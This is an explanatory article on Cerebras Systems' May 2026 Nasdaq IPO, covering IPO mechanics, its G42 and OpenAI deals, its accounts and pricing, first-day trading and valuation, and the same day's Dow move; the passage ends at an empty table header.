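# Cerebras's May 2026 stock market debut as a test for later AI share offerings

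## How share offerings work, and who was waiting to list in early 2026

Cerebras Systems is a Californian company that makes computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). On 14 May 2026 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The sale raised $5.55 billion, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake*. Three much larger companies were then preparing their own IPOs: SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had absorbed his AI firm xAI in February; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Because Cerebras went first, investors, bankers, lawyers and reporters treated its reception as an early sign of whether the public would buy shares in the other three.

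### From prospectus to first trade

Before offering shares to the general public, a US company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, or qualify for an exemption. It usually registers on Form S-1. Most of that form is the prospectus, which sets out the company's business, accounts and risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check it against disclosure and accounting rules but, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. A company may submit its first drafts confidentially, which keeps its accounts from competitors while the staff ask for changes. It must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before formal marketing begins.

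That marketing is called the roadshow. Executives and the investment banks managing the sale (the underwriters) present the company to investors, normally with a price range in the prospectus. For example, an invented company, Acme Chips, might offer 10 million newly created shares at $16 to $18 each, bringing its total to 100 million shares.

During the roadshow, the banks compile an order book, a record of how many shares each investor wants and at what price. If investors ask for 80 million Acme shares, the offering is eight times oversubscribed. That ratio tends to overstate demand, because the orders are only indications of interest and investors who expect to receive a fraction of their request have reason to ask for more. Shortly before trading starts, Acme and its banks set the offer price, which is what the investors chosen to receive shares pay. Because orders are strong, they set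 it above the range, at $20, and Acme raises $200 million.

Acme wants that price to be as high as possible. The banks also benefit from a high price, because their fee is typically a percentage of the money raised. But they have to sell every share, and to clients they will want to sell to again, so a discount helps them too. They allocate the shares mostly to mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. Other people can usually buy only once the shares trade on the exchange, where the first trade may be far from the offer price.

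Suppose Acme closes its first day at $30. Its first-day return, the percentage change from the offer price to that day's closing price, is 50%. The money left on the table is the number of shares sold multiplied by the dollar difference between those two prices, or 10 million times $10, which is $100 million. That gain belongs to the investors who received allocations, and Acme might have raised some of it by setting a higher offer price. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, tabulates both measures for US offerings back to 1980 in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). Neither measure shows the return for someone who bought at the opening trade.

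On the first day, only the 10 million Acme shares just sold can be traded. These shares, called the float, are a tenth of the company, but their price sets the value of all of it. Founders, employees and early investors hold most of the other shares under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, typically 180 days. SEC staff warn that a small float can sharply raise the price of a popular issue, and that the price may fall when a lock-up ends and many shares reach the market together.

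The banks usually also hold an over-allotment option, or "greenshoe", which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. CP24's *SpaceX targets US$1.75 trillion valuation including greenshoe option in record IPO* (2026) gives the usual limit as 15%. Acme's banks would sell 11.5 million shares at the outset, 1.5 million more than Acme has issued. If the price rises, they use the option to buy the extra shares from Acme, which receives another $30 million. If it falls, they can buy the 1.5 million shares on the exchange instead, which supports the price for a while. Early trading after the offering, in what bankers call the aftermarket, can therefore look steadier than it would without the banks' purchases.

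Acme's value also depends on which shares are counted. At the first day's closing price of $30, its 100 million issued shares are worth $3 billion. If employees and business partners hold options, warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and stock awards over another 20 million shares, its fully diluted value is $3.6 billion. Two accurate news reports about the same company can therefore differ by a fifth. Ritter uses issued shares in his tables and acknowledges that this understates the value of companies such as Facebook, whose staff held many valuable options.

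### What an open window means

Bankers and lawyers say the IPO "window" is open when investors will buy new shares at prices companies can accept, and when markets are calm enough for a company to get from launch to pricing without a sharp market fall. A company is exposed to that risk for about a month, according to ION Analytics' *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026). In *Capital Markets Lawyers Wait for Windows of War Calm to Pounce* (Strom, 2026), Bob Hayward, a partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, says that judging whether the window is open is "a little bit of art over science".

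Companies therefore watch each other's offerings before launching their own. If an offering fails, the failure is public, and the company has already opened its accounts to competitors. Clear Street, a brokerage group, and Liftoff Mobile, which the investment firm Blackstone backs, both halted offerings in February 2026 just before they were due to price, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. By watching another company's offering, a company can learn much of the same information without taking those risks, including how investors value a similar business, how many orders they place, and whether the buyers still have a gain some weeks later. The gain matters because the same institutions buy into many IPOs, and losses on the last few make them warier of the next. David Peinsipp of the law firm Cooley told Strom that it takes "a good handful of well-traded IPOs" before people start to pay attention,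 and that many of his clients were ready and waiting for that to happen.

For companies that need very large sums, a large offering is a more useful test than a small one because it has to draw on the same big funds that they will approach. Bankers were already reasoning this way in April, before Cerebras sold any shares. Bloomberg Law's *Wave of $15 Billion US IPOs Runs Headlong Into War’s New Phase* (2026) described them as looking to a run of offerings, led by a $2.23 billion sale by the ventilation company Madison Air Solutions, to make SpaceX's offering easier.

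### The market from 2021 to April 2026

Reports on the Cerebras debut often mention the long shortage of IPOs before it. The Next Web, for example, cited 31 US technology IPOs in 2025, down from 121 in 2021. Those numbers come from tables Ritter updated in December 2025, which exclude biotechnology companies, offerings priced below $5 a share, foreign companies' depositary receipts and blank-cheque companies (shells that raise money in order to buy a business later). The research firm Renaissance Capital's count, which covers all industries but also excludes blank-cheque companies, shows the same collapse and slow recovery.

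| Year | US technology IPOs (Ritter) | All US IPOs (Renaissance Capital) | Money raised by all US IPOs (Renaissance Capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 121 | 397 | $142.4 billion |
| 2022 | 6 | 71 | $7.7 billion |
| 2023 | 9 | 109 | $19.5 billion |
| 2024 | 14 | 150 | $29.6 billion |
| 2025 | 31 | 202 | $44.0 billion |

Comparing 2025 with 2021 makes 2025 look worse than it was, because Ritter's count for 2021 is the highest since the dot-com year of 2000. From 2010 to 2019 there were about 37 technology IPOs a year on average, and 2025 came close to that. IPOs were scarce from 2022 to 2024. The companies that listed in 2025 were also big, with an average market value of about $8.0 billion on the first day, compared with $6.2 billion in 2021.

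The other widely used figure is the value of "exits", the sales and stock market listings through which venture capital funds turn their holdings into money. NVCA (2026), the trade association of US venture investors, used data from the research firm PitchBook to put the exit value of venture-backed companies at $217.1 billion in 2025. That was more than double the 2024 total but only 27% of the $790.7 billion of 2021. Forty-nine IPOs accounted for $105.2 billion of the 2025 total. Another 859 private US companies worth at least $1 billion each, with a combined value of $4.34 trillion, were still waiting for an exit, and their number was growing by 80 to 90 a year. Because exits were scarce, the funds' own backers received $322 billion less between 2022 and 2024 than they paid in.

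The 2025 exit figure was out of date by the time Cerebras listed. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), drawing on the same data series, reported $347.3 billion in exits for the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record. SpaceX bought xAI that quarter at a value of $250 billion, which would account for most of the total if PitchBook counted it. That deal was an all-stock merger between two of Musk's companies, so it is weak evidence of renewed demand from public investors.

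Estimates of how much IPOs raised in the same quarter differ widely. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) counted 34 offerings that raised $9.9 billion, down from 41 and $13.2 billion in the previous quarter. It blamed the decline on falling technology shares, tariffs, trouble in private credit and war in the Middle East. But the data company LSEG, cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility* (2026), reported that US companies raised more than $23 billion through IPOs, up 91% from a year earlier. Renaissance Capital excludes blank-cheque companies, which were having their busiest spell since 2021, and this probably explains much of the gap. Investors were still putting money into IPOs, but seven of the quarter's ten largest were trading below their offer price at the start of April, with a median decline of 28%, according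 to Insurance Journal.

New listings were "mostly dormant", in Strom's words, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February. The advisory firm Stout (2026), whose count is much broader than Ritter's, recorded 40 US listings in February and 16 in March. New filings also fell from February to March, which ION Analytics had not seen since the start of the Covid pandemic. A sell-off in software shares also contributed to the slowdown. Clear Street and Liftoff had pulled back in February, when investors were selling these shares for fear that AI would displace the companies' products. Shari Mager of the accounting firm KPMG told ION Analytics that the sell-off had pushed the market into a "wait-and-see mode". ION Analytics named Cerebras among the companies that had papers on file and were monitoring conditions.

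A ceasefire in April improved investors' mood within days. Five large offerings raised more than $5 billion over one Thursday and Friday, and all five rose on their first day of trading, by an average of 36.5%. One of them, the drone maker Aevex, had sped up its roadshow to fit inside a two-week truce.

### The queue in early May 2026

None of the three big candidates had published a prospectus by early May. The public learned of their targets from unnamed sources, and every figure for a future offering could still change.

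SpaceX was the furthest along. A sale of existing shares by employees and investors valued it at $800 billion in December 2025. Its February merger with xAI valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, with SpaceX making up $1 trillion and xAI the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). By early April, the company hoped to raise $75 billion at a valuation of up to $1.75 trillion, RTÉ's *SpaceX lays out IPO details, targets early June roadshow, sources say* reported. It planned to publish its prospectus in late May and start the roadshow in the week of 8 June, with 21 banks on the deal. Musk wanted to reserve up to 30% of the shares for small investors, while most companies reserve 5% to 10%.

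At those terms, SpaceX would sell a little over 4% of the company and raise more than all 202 US IPOs of 2025 combined. The largest IPO to that point was the oil company Saudi Aramco's in 2019, which raised $29.4 billion. How far a SpaceX sale would test demand for AI was less clear. Hughes and Lipschultz (2026), in *SpaceX said to plan public IPO filing as soon as Wednesday*, cited an estimate that rockets and satellites would bring in most of the company's revenue in 2026, a total approaching $20 billion, and xAI less than $1 billion. Their article, published the day after the Cerebras debut, also gave a firmer timetable, with a listing on 12 June, and a valuation target of more than $2 trillion.

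OpenAI was the more valuable of the two AI laboratories, based on completed funding rounds. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Its IPO plans were older and vaguer. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) described preliminary talks in October 2025 about raising at least $60 billion. By January the company was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), though it did not expect to make a profit until 2030.

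Malik's *OpenAI IPO* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, doubted the company would be ready to list that year, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pressed for the fourth quarter. The two later denied any friction. PitchBook's *OpenAI the IPO that cannot afford to wait* (2026), an analysts' note from the second quarter, argued that mid- to late 2027 was more realistic because investors would need several more quarters to see how OpenAI could carry $1.15 trillion in infrastructure commitments. But OpenAI had a direct financial reason to list. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in the March round, with $35 billion of it dependent on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

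Anthropic's value was the hardest to determine. Its last completed round, earlier in the year, had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Two days before the Cerebras debut, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported early talks at well over twice that valuation, with no terms signed. The company was considering an IPO as soon as October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026). Some bankers expected the IPO to raise more than $60 billion, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*.

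The Next Web reported that the three companies were seeking more than $150 billion in total, and the separate reports add up to about $195 billion. Both totals exceed what all 397 US IPOs raised in 2021, the record year. Bankers and investors disagreed about how this would affect other companies planning to list. Some told ION Analytics that an offering as large as SpaceX's would absorb investors' attention and leave less room for other issuers, while others expected it to draw new money into related industries. Matthew Wolfe, a technology banker at William Blair, said that companies were already slowing their preparations in anticipation of the very large offerings. Companies that wanted to sell shares before SpaceX's roadshow began had until early June.

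## How Cerebras came to market, 2024 to 13 May 2026

Cerebras first published a prospectus in September 2024, withdrew it in October 2025 and filed again in April 2026. Between the two filings, its main source of future revenue shifted from Abu Dhabi to OpenAI, one of the three companies waiting to list after it.

### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print dozens of chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes a single processor out of almost the whole wafer. The current version, the WSE-3, is a square about 21 centimetres across. Cerebras (2026) says in its final prospectus, dated 13 May, that the chip is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200.

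The size matters mostly for inference, or running a trained model to answer users. The processor must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, so the speed of the answer depends heavily on how fast it can read them. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, keeps most of that data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras fits 44 gigabytes of faster memory on the wafer itself, spread among 900,000 small computing cores. Larger models run across several linked machines.

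Earlier attempts to sell wafer-sized processors all failed. One difficulty is that a larger chip is more likely to contain a manufacturing flaw. Cerebras builds spare parts into the chip and routes signals around any that are faulty. The company claims to deliver answers up to 15 times faster than the leading GPU systems, based on tests on open-source models. The figure does not account for cost.

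Customers can install the machines in their own buildings or rent access to them through the cloud. Hardware brought in $358.4 million of the company's $510.0 million of revenue in 2025, and "cloud and other services" brought in the remaining $151.6 million. The services revenue includes inference, but also support for machines already sold to customers in Abu Dhabi, which Cerebras names first when it explains the growth in 2025. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026), a research note, counts all the services revenue as inference, so it overstates the size of that business when it concludes that inference grew from nothing in 2023 to 30% of sales.

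### The first attempt

Cerebras (2024) left the number of shares and the price blank in a draft submitted to the SEC that year. The company withdrew the offering without having set terms, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).

The difficulty was Cerebras's largest customer, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that supplied 85% of its revenue in 2024 and had also agreed to become a large shareholder. In May 2024, a G42 affiliate agreed to pay $335 million for 22.9 million shares, or $14.66 each. G42 also received an option to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount if it ordered between $500 million and $5 billion of further products and services. The share purchase needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for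 national security risks.

In July 2024, Cerebras and G42 asked CFIUS to approve G42's purchase of Cerebras shares. In September they changed the purchase to non-voting shares, but the review was still open at the end of the year. In early 2025, after discussions with CFIUS, they agreed in principle to remove G42 from the existing share agreement. Any later purchase would need a new contract and be for non-voting shares. They also agreed to drop the price and volume commitments from their commercial contract. On that basis CFIUS let them withdraw their request on 27 March 2025, so the case ended without a formal ruling. G42 did not complete the purchase by the 15 April deadline, and the deal lapsed.

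Sacra links the withdrawal of the IPO to regulatory scrutiny and concern about how much of Cerebras's revenue came from G42. Both probably delayed the offering, but the dates suggest they were not the whole reason for abandoning it. Cerebras withdrew in October 2025, six months after the G42 purchase had lapsed. By then it was completing a private share sale that raised $1.1 billion at $36.23 a share. That money reduced its need for a public offering, and its 2024 prospectus was out of date.

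G42 became a shareholder anyway, through warrants that Cerebras gave it in December 2025 and April 2026. G42 exercised them all, buying a total of 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. Those shares were worth about $650 million at the May 2026 offer price. If G42 had bought the 22.9 million shares for $335 million, they would have been worth $4.2 billion at the same price.

### The accounts

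Revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, and much faster in dollar terms after that. The table shows the main prospectus figures for the two years before the offering. MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| Share of revenue from G42 | 85% | 24% |
| Share of revenue from MBZUAI | under 10% | 62% |
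| Gross margin | 42% | 39% |
| Operating loss | $101.4 million | $145.9 million |
| Gain or loss on commitments to sell shares | loss of $401.3 million | gain of $363.3 million |
| Net result | loss of $481.6 million | profit of $237.8 million |

The profit in 2025 came from the lapsed G42 deal. Cerebras had promised to sell G42 shares at $14.66. By the end of 2024 it valued those shares at $30.56, so honoring that price would have meant giving up $15.90 on each of 22.9 million shares. Cerebras recorded the total, $363.3 million, as a liability. When the deal lapsed, it removed the liability and booked the same amount as a gain, although it received no cash.

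Excluding that gain and the matching charge in 2024, Cerebras's loss grew from about $80 million in 2024 to about $125 million in 2025, while its reported result improved by $719 million. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026), an analyst note on the April filing, also attributes the whole profit to the G42 liability.

News reports gave two figures for Cerebras's profit, $237.8 million and $87.9 million, and both are in the prospectus. Private investors held preferred shares with a claim on $150.0 million of the larger figure, which left $87.9 million for common shareholders. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) reported the smaller figure as net income.

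Cerebras still depended heavily on two customers in 2025, although G42's share of revenue fell from 85% to 24%. G42 and MBZUAI, which accounting rules class as related parties, together supplied 86% of revenue that year. All other customers spent about $71 million. Cerebras also disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls and told investors to expect a significantly lower gross margin in the near term, partly because of the cost of adding cloud capacity quickly.

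### The OpenAI contract

Cerebras signed its contract with OpenAI in December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. Some reports valued the contract at more than $10 billion, and devtake's *Cerebras files for an IPO again, this time with $510M in revenue* attributed that figure to the April filing. In the final prospectus, Cerebras values the contract at more than $20 billion, about forty times the company's 2025 revenue. Cerebras had earned no revenue from the contract by the end of 2025.

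OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). Cerebras is to install it in stages between 2026 and 2028. Each stage has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. It can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras misses delivery dates or its service falls below a certain level.

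OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion in January 2026, at 6% interest, to help pay for engineering, manufacturing and data centres. Cerebras can repay the loan in cash or in computing capacity, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid in capacity. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once.

Finally, OpenAI is a potential shareholder. Cerebras gave it a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them. At the offer price they were worth $6.2 billion. OpenAI earns the right to them in steps:

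- 4.5 million shares when Cerebras received the loan;
- 5.6 million once Cerebras's average market value over 30 days exceeds $40 billion, or once OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever comes first;
- 23.4 million as Cerebras delivers capacity, with the last of them available only if OpenAI takes up its whole option and buys 2,000 megawatts.

Most of the warrant is in effect a volume discount that Cerebras gives in shares. Cerebras accounts for it similarly, by deducting the value of customers' warrants from revenue over time. It told investors that this would slow its reported growth from the first quarter of 2026.

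At the end of 2025 Cerebras had a backlog of $24.6 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. It attributed "a significant amount" of this to OpenAI. Dividing $20 billion by $24.6 billion puts OpenAI's share at about 80%, but this estimate is rough because the two totals cover slightly different things. For example, the backlog includes some data-centre costs that OpenAI will reimburse. Cerebras expected to recognise about 15% of the backlog, or $3.7 billion, by the end of 2027, 43% over the following two years and the rest later.

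### Whether the contract solved customer concentration

Analysts disagreed about how much the OpenAI contract had changed the company's prospects. Sacra wrote that Cerebras had refiled with a "cleaner story", while TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, wrote in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that the company had not addressed customer concentration.

Sacra has a point about politics, because the largest future customer was now American and no foreign investor was waiting for national security approval. The prospectus supports TechInsights on customer concentration. Two related customers in Abu Dhabi still supplied most of the revenue, and one in San Francisco accounted for most of the backlog. Cerebras told investors it expected to depend on all three.

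The contract also makes it harder for Cerebras to find other large customers, because an exclusivity clause stops it from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras acknowledged that the clause might keep it from working with leading AI companies and limit its ability to diversify.

The other large new customer was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which agreed in March 2026 to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres. They had signed a term sheet that was binding on price and on an initial lease, but still had to negotiate the final agreements. AWS was not fully independent of OpenAI either, since Amazon had just agreed to make a large investment in OpenAI.

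OpenAI's ability to pay depended in turn on raising more money. Its expected profits were years away, and it had committed far more to other suppliers than to Cerebras. Most of Amazon's money was conditional, and an IPO was one way to release it. Anyone who bought Cerebras shares was therefore also betting that investors would keep funding OpenAI. This made Cerebras a more relevant but less independent test for OpenAI's own IPO than an ordinary chip company would have been.

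### From $115 to $185 a share

Cerebras's value rose quickly before the roadshow. In December 2025 it bought back shares from employees at $36.23, the price private investors had paid that autumn. That month it valued the shares under the new OpenAI and G42 warrants at $82.02 each. Early in 2026 it sold another $1 billion of shares to private investors at $89.02. That round valued the company at about $23 billion, according to devtake. Cerebras was seeking about the same valuation when it filed in April, according to Futurum Group.

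Early estimates for the IPO were much lower than the final result. In March, Bloomberg's sources said it could raise about $2 billion, and Renaissance Capital gave the same estimate when Cerebras published its prospectus on 17 April. Cerebras' *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 4 May, gave the first price range, offering 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. It came 17 days after the April filing, just over the 15-day minimum. A week later, Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised both the number of shares and the range. On 13 May, the company set a price well above the new range.

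| Date | Shares offered | Price per share | Money raised at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115 to $125 | $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150 to $160 | $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion |
| Including the over-allotment | 34.5 million | $185 | $6.38 billion |

Cerebras and its banks responded to strong demand mostly by raising the price. The final price was 54% above the middle of the first price range, while the number of shares grew by only 7%. That price was about twice what private investors had paid three or four months earlier, and five times what they had paid the previous autumn.

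Some press reports said investors ordered 20 times the shares on sale, and others said 25 times. Banks do not publish their order books, so outsiders cannot check either figure. Both may describe the same orders, since 700 million shares would be 25 times the original 28 million but about 20 times the 34.5 million that the banks eventually sold. The reports may also date from different days of the roadshow. Even orders for 20 times 30 million shares, at $185 each, would total $111 billion, two and a half times what all US IPOs raised in 2025, so investors must have asked for more shares than they wanted.

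Cerebras sold all the shares itself, so existing shareholders received none of the proceeds directly. The banks kept $130.4 million, a fee of 2.35%. After other costs, Cerebras received about $5.41 billion, of which it set aside $416 million to pay taxes on employees' stock awards. *Cerebras Systems $6.4 billion IPO*, a notice from the banks' lawyers, Davis Polk, confirms that the banks also bought the 4.5 million over-allotment shares. Reports of $5.55 billion and $6.4 billion are both correct, because only the larger figure includes those shares.

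The prospectus listed 215 million issued shares after the sale, worth $39.8 billion at the offer price, or 78 times 2025 revenue. Including all options, warrants and stock awards, and some shares issued early in 2026, the fully diluted value was about $57 billion. The OpenAI warrant is the largest part of the difference. New investors bought 14% of the issued shares but received less than 1% of the votes, because each share held by earlier owners carried 20 votes.

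Cerebras also departed from the usual 180-day lock-up. Employees below executive level could sell up to 2.5 million shares on the first day of trading, and another 2.5 million on the second if the first day's closing price was more than 33% above the offer price. Insiders could sell roughly 28 million to 30 million more shares soon after Cerebras reported first-quarter results, and about 36 million after second-quarter results. Further batches followed every two weeks from 19 August to 28 October, and the remaining restrictions were due to end by November. This schedule spread out the selling but let it begin much earlier.

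Latham & Watkins (2026), the company's law firm, called the offering the largest US IPO of the year to that point. Reports disagreed about which earlier technology IPO had last been larger. Some named Uber, which listed in 2019, and others, including The Next Web, named the software company Snowflake, which listed in 2020. Uber raised $8.1 billion, while Snowflake raised about $3.4 billion, well below Cerebras's total even without the over-allotment. The British chip designer Arm also raised less, about $4.9 billion, when it listed in New York in 2023. Cerebras's was therefore the largest US technology IPO since Uber's, unless Rivian, an electric vehicle maker that raised almost $12 billion in 2021, counts as a technology company.

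## The first day of trading and the record stock market, 14 May 2026

Cerebras shares opened on Nasdaq on Thursday 14 May at $350, 89% above the $185 that chosen investors had agreed to pay the evening before. They rose as high as $386.34, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras on the IPO Launch Pad*, and closed at $311.07, a first-day return of 68%.

Nasdaq sets the opening price of a new listing through an auction, which finds the price at which the most buy and sell orders match. Once continuous trading begins, the price can swing widely because the shares have never traded on an exchange before. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) reported that Nasdaq halted trading in Cerebras for volatility during the day. US exchanges automatically pause trading in a share, normally for five minutes, when its price moves too far from its average over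 the previous five minutes.

Headlines reported different gains depending on when they were written. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026), which Fortune published at 1:26 p.m., reported that the shares opened at more than double the offer price. The shares passed that level, $370, only after the opening trade and closed well below it.

Investors' results that day also depended on when they bought. Those who received shares from the banks had gained $126.07 a share by the close. Those who bought at the first trade had lost $38.93 a share, or 11%, and those who bought at the peak had lost 19%. Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* emphasised the enthusiasm of individual investors, most of whom could buy only on the exchange. Many of these individual investors probably ended the day with a loss.

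### Two market values, $67 billion and $95 billion

Bloomberg Law valued Cerebras at $67 billion at the close, while GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* valued it at about $95 billion. Both used a share price of $311.07. The smaller figure is based on the 215.1 million shares that Cerebras expected to have outstanding after the sale, and the larger is a fully diluted value based on about 305 million shares.

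The difference is about 90 million shares that people and companies could receive later. Cerebras's prospectus lists 33.4 million under the OpenAI warrant, 28.4 million under employees' options, 24.7 million under stock awards and 2.7 million under another warrant. It also lists 3.7 million issued in early 2026, after the date of its main share count. These add up to about 93 million, so the fully diluted value probably leaves out some of them.

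The $67 billion figure slightly understates the company's value because it excludes employees' options, which let them buy shares for $4.97 on average and so give them a strong incentive to exercise. But the $95 billion figure includes shares that may never be issued. Much of the OpenAI warrant depends on future purchases, and the founders will receive 9 million of the stock awards only if Cerebras meets market-based targets.

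| | Share price | Gain on offer price | Value of issued shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $185.00 | – | $40 billion | $56 billion |
| First trade | $350.00 | 89% | $75 billion | $107 billion |
| Day's high | $386.34 | 109% | $83 billion | $118 billion |
| Close | $311.07 | 68% | $67 billion | $95 billion |

Mixing the company's fully diluted value with the value of its issued shares can make the day's fall look much larger than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) put the company's value at more than $100 billion early on and $67 billion at the close, which suggests that it lost at least a third of its value in an afternoon. The first figure must be fully diluted, because the issued shares were never worth more than $83 billion that day. On either measure, the fall from the day's high to the close was 19%.

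Comparisons of the company's value over longer periods can also mislead. GamesBeat compared the $95 billion with the $8.1 billion valuation of September 2025, an almost twelvefold rise. But an investor who paid $36.23 a share in that funding round held shares worth only 8.6 times what they had paid, because Cerebras had since issued many more shares and promised others.

The price was very high relative to sales by any of these counts. At the close, the issued shares were worth 131 times the company's 2025 revenue, up from 78 times at the offer price, and the fully diluted value was 186 times revenue. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gave a multiple of nearly 140, based on a value close to $70 billion, and called the valuation "nose-bleed". Buyers were paying mainly for contracts that Cerebras had yet to fulfil, but the issued shares' $67 billion value was 2.7 times the whole $24.6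 billion backlog.

OpenAI gained from the rise too. If it earned its whole warrant, the shares would be worth $10.4 billion at the closing price, up from $6.2 billion at the offer price. Cerebras's market value was also far above the warrant's $40 billion threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that Sam Altman personally held Cerebras shares worth about $16.5 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held about $14.4 million.

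### Money left on the table

Cerebras sold 30 million shares for $126.07 less each than the closing price, so it raised $3.8 billion less than it would have at that price. The difference rises to $4.3 billion with the 4.5 million over-allotment shares included. The $3.8 billion is more than seven times the company's 2025 revenue and 29 times the fee it paid the banks.

The earlier owners' stake in Cerebras shrank more than it needed to. At $311.07 a share, the company could have raised the same $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares, which would have left the earlier owners with 91% of the issued shares instead of 86%.

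That calculation assumes that the banks could have sold the whole offering at the closing price, which they had no way of knowing. Investors placed their orders when the price range went no higher than $160. Some would have asked for fewer shares at $311, or none. The closing price also came from trading in a small part of the company. The 30 million shares were 14% of those in issue, and the over-allotment raised this to 16%. Employees could sell up to 2.5 million more on the first day, so at most 37 million shares, about a sixth of the total, were available to trade. With so few shares available, the closing price may have been well above what most investors in the order book would have paid.

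Some of the gain went to people Cerebras had chosen. At its request, the banks reserved up to 1.5 million of the 30 million shares for certain long-serving employees and for people named by management, who could include business contacts, friends and relatives. If they bought all the reserved shares at $185, they had a paper gain of $189 million by the close. The lock-up covered only those already bound by it for other reasons, so most could sell at once.

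The close was also well above $246, the level that allowed employees to sell their second batch of shares the next day.

### The Dow's return to 50,000

The main US share indices all rose that day. AP's *Cisco leads Wall Street to more records* (2026) lists the closing levels, and Briefing.com lists the gains since the start of the year.

| Index | Close on 14 May | Change on the day | Change since 1 January |
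|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 50,063.46 | +370.26 (0.7%) | +4.2% |
| S&P 500 | 7,501.24 | +56.99 (0.8%) | +9.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 26,635.22 | +232.88 (0.9%) | +14.6% |

On 14 May, the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers almost every share listed on Nasdaq, both set records. The Dow did not set a record, but it closed above 50,000 for the first time since the Iran war began. It had first passed that level on 6 February, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Industrial Average Celebrates 130 Years as Iconic American Benchmark* (2026), and then fell back. It briefly reached 50,000 again on 6 May (Suresh, *CSCO, NVDA, AMZN, CAT, AAPL, UNH*, 2026).

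Cerebras had no direct part in this, because it was not one of the Dow's 30 companies. The Dow weights companies by share price, while the other two indices weight them by market value. Its owner adds up the price of one share in each company and divides the total by a number called the divisor, so a company with a high share price counts for more than a larger company with a low one. In March 2025, for example, the bank Goldman Sachs had the greatest weight in the Dow with a market value of about $167 billion, while Apple, worth $3.3 trillion, was outside the top ten.

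The owner adjusts the divisor when a member splits its shares or a new company joins, so that the index does not jump. Surf Wiki's *Dow Jones Industrial Average* gives the divisor before the change of 29 June 2026 as 0.16242563904928. A $1 rise in any member's share price therefore added 6.16 points to the index (one divided by the divisor).

Several market reports, including Hyerczyk's (2026) *Dow Jones and S&P500*, written during the session, credited the Dow's rise mostly to Cisco Systems, a networking equipment maker that had just published strong quarterly results. The brokerage Webull gave most of the credit to Goldman Sachs and the machinery maker Caterpillar, which both have high share prices.

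The Dow's divisor can settle part of this disagreement. Cisco's shares rose by $13.66, which added 84 points, or 23% of the Dow's gain. Nvidia's rise of $9.92 added 61 points. Boeing reduced the gain. Its shares fell by 4.68%, according to Trading Economics' *The Dow Jones Index Closes 0.75% Higher* (2026), or about $11.26 each, based on the prices in Briefing.com's 1:30 p.m. *Stock Market Update*.

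| Company | Change in share price | Effect on the Dow |
|---|---|---|
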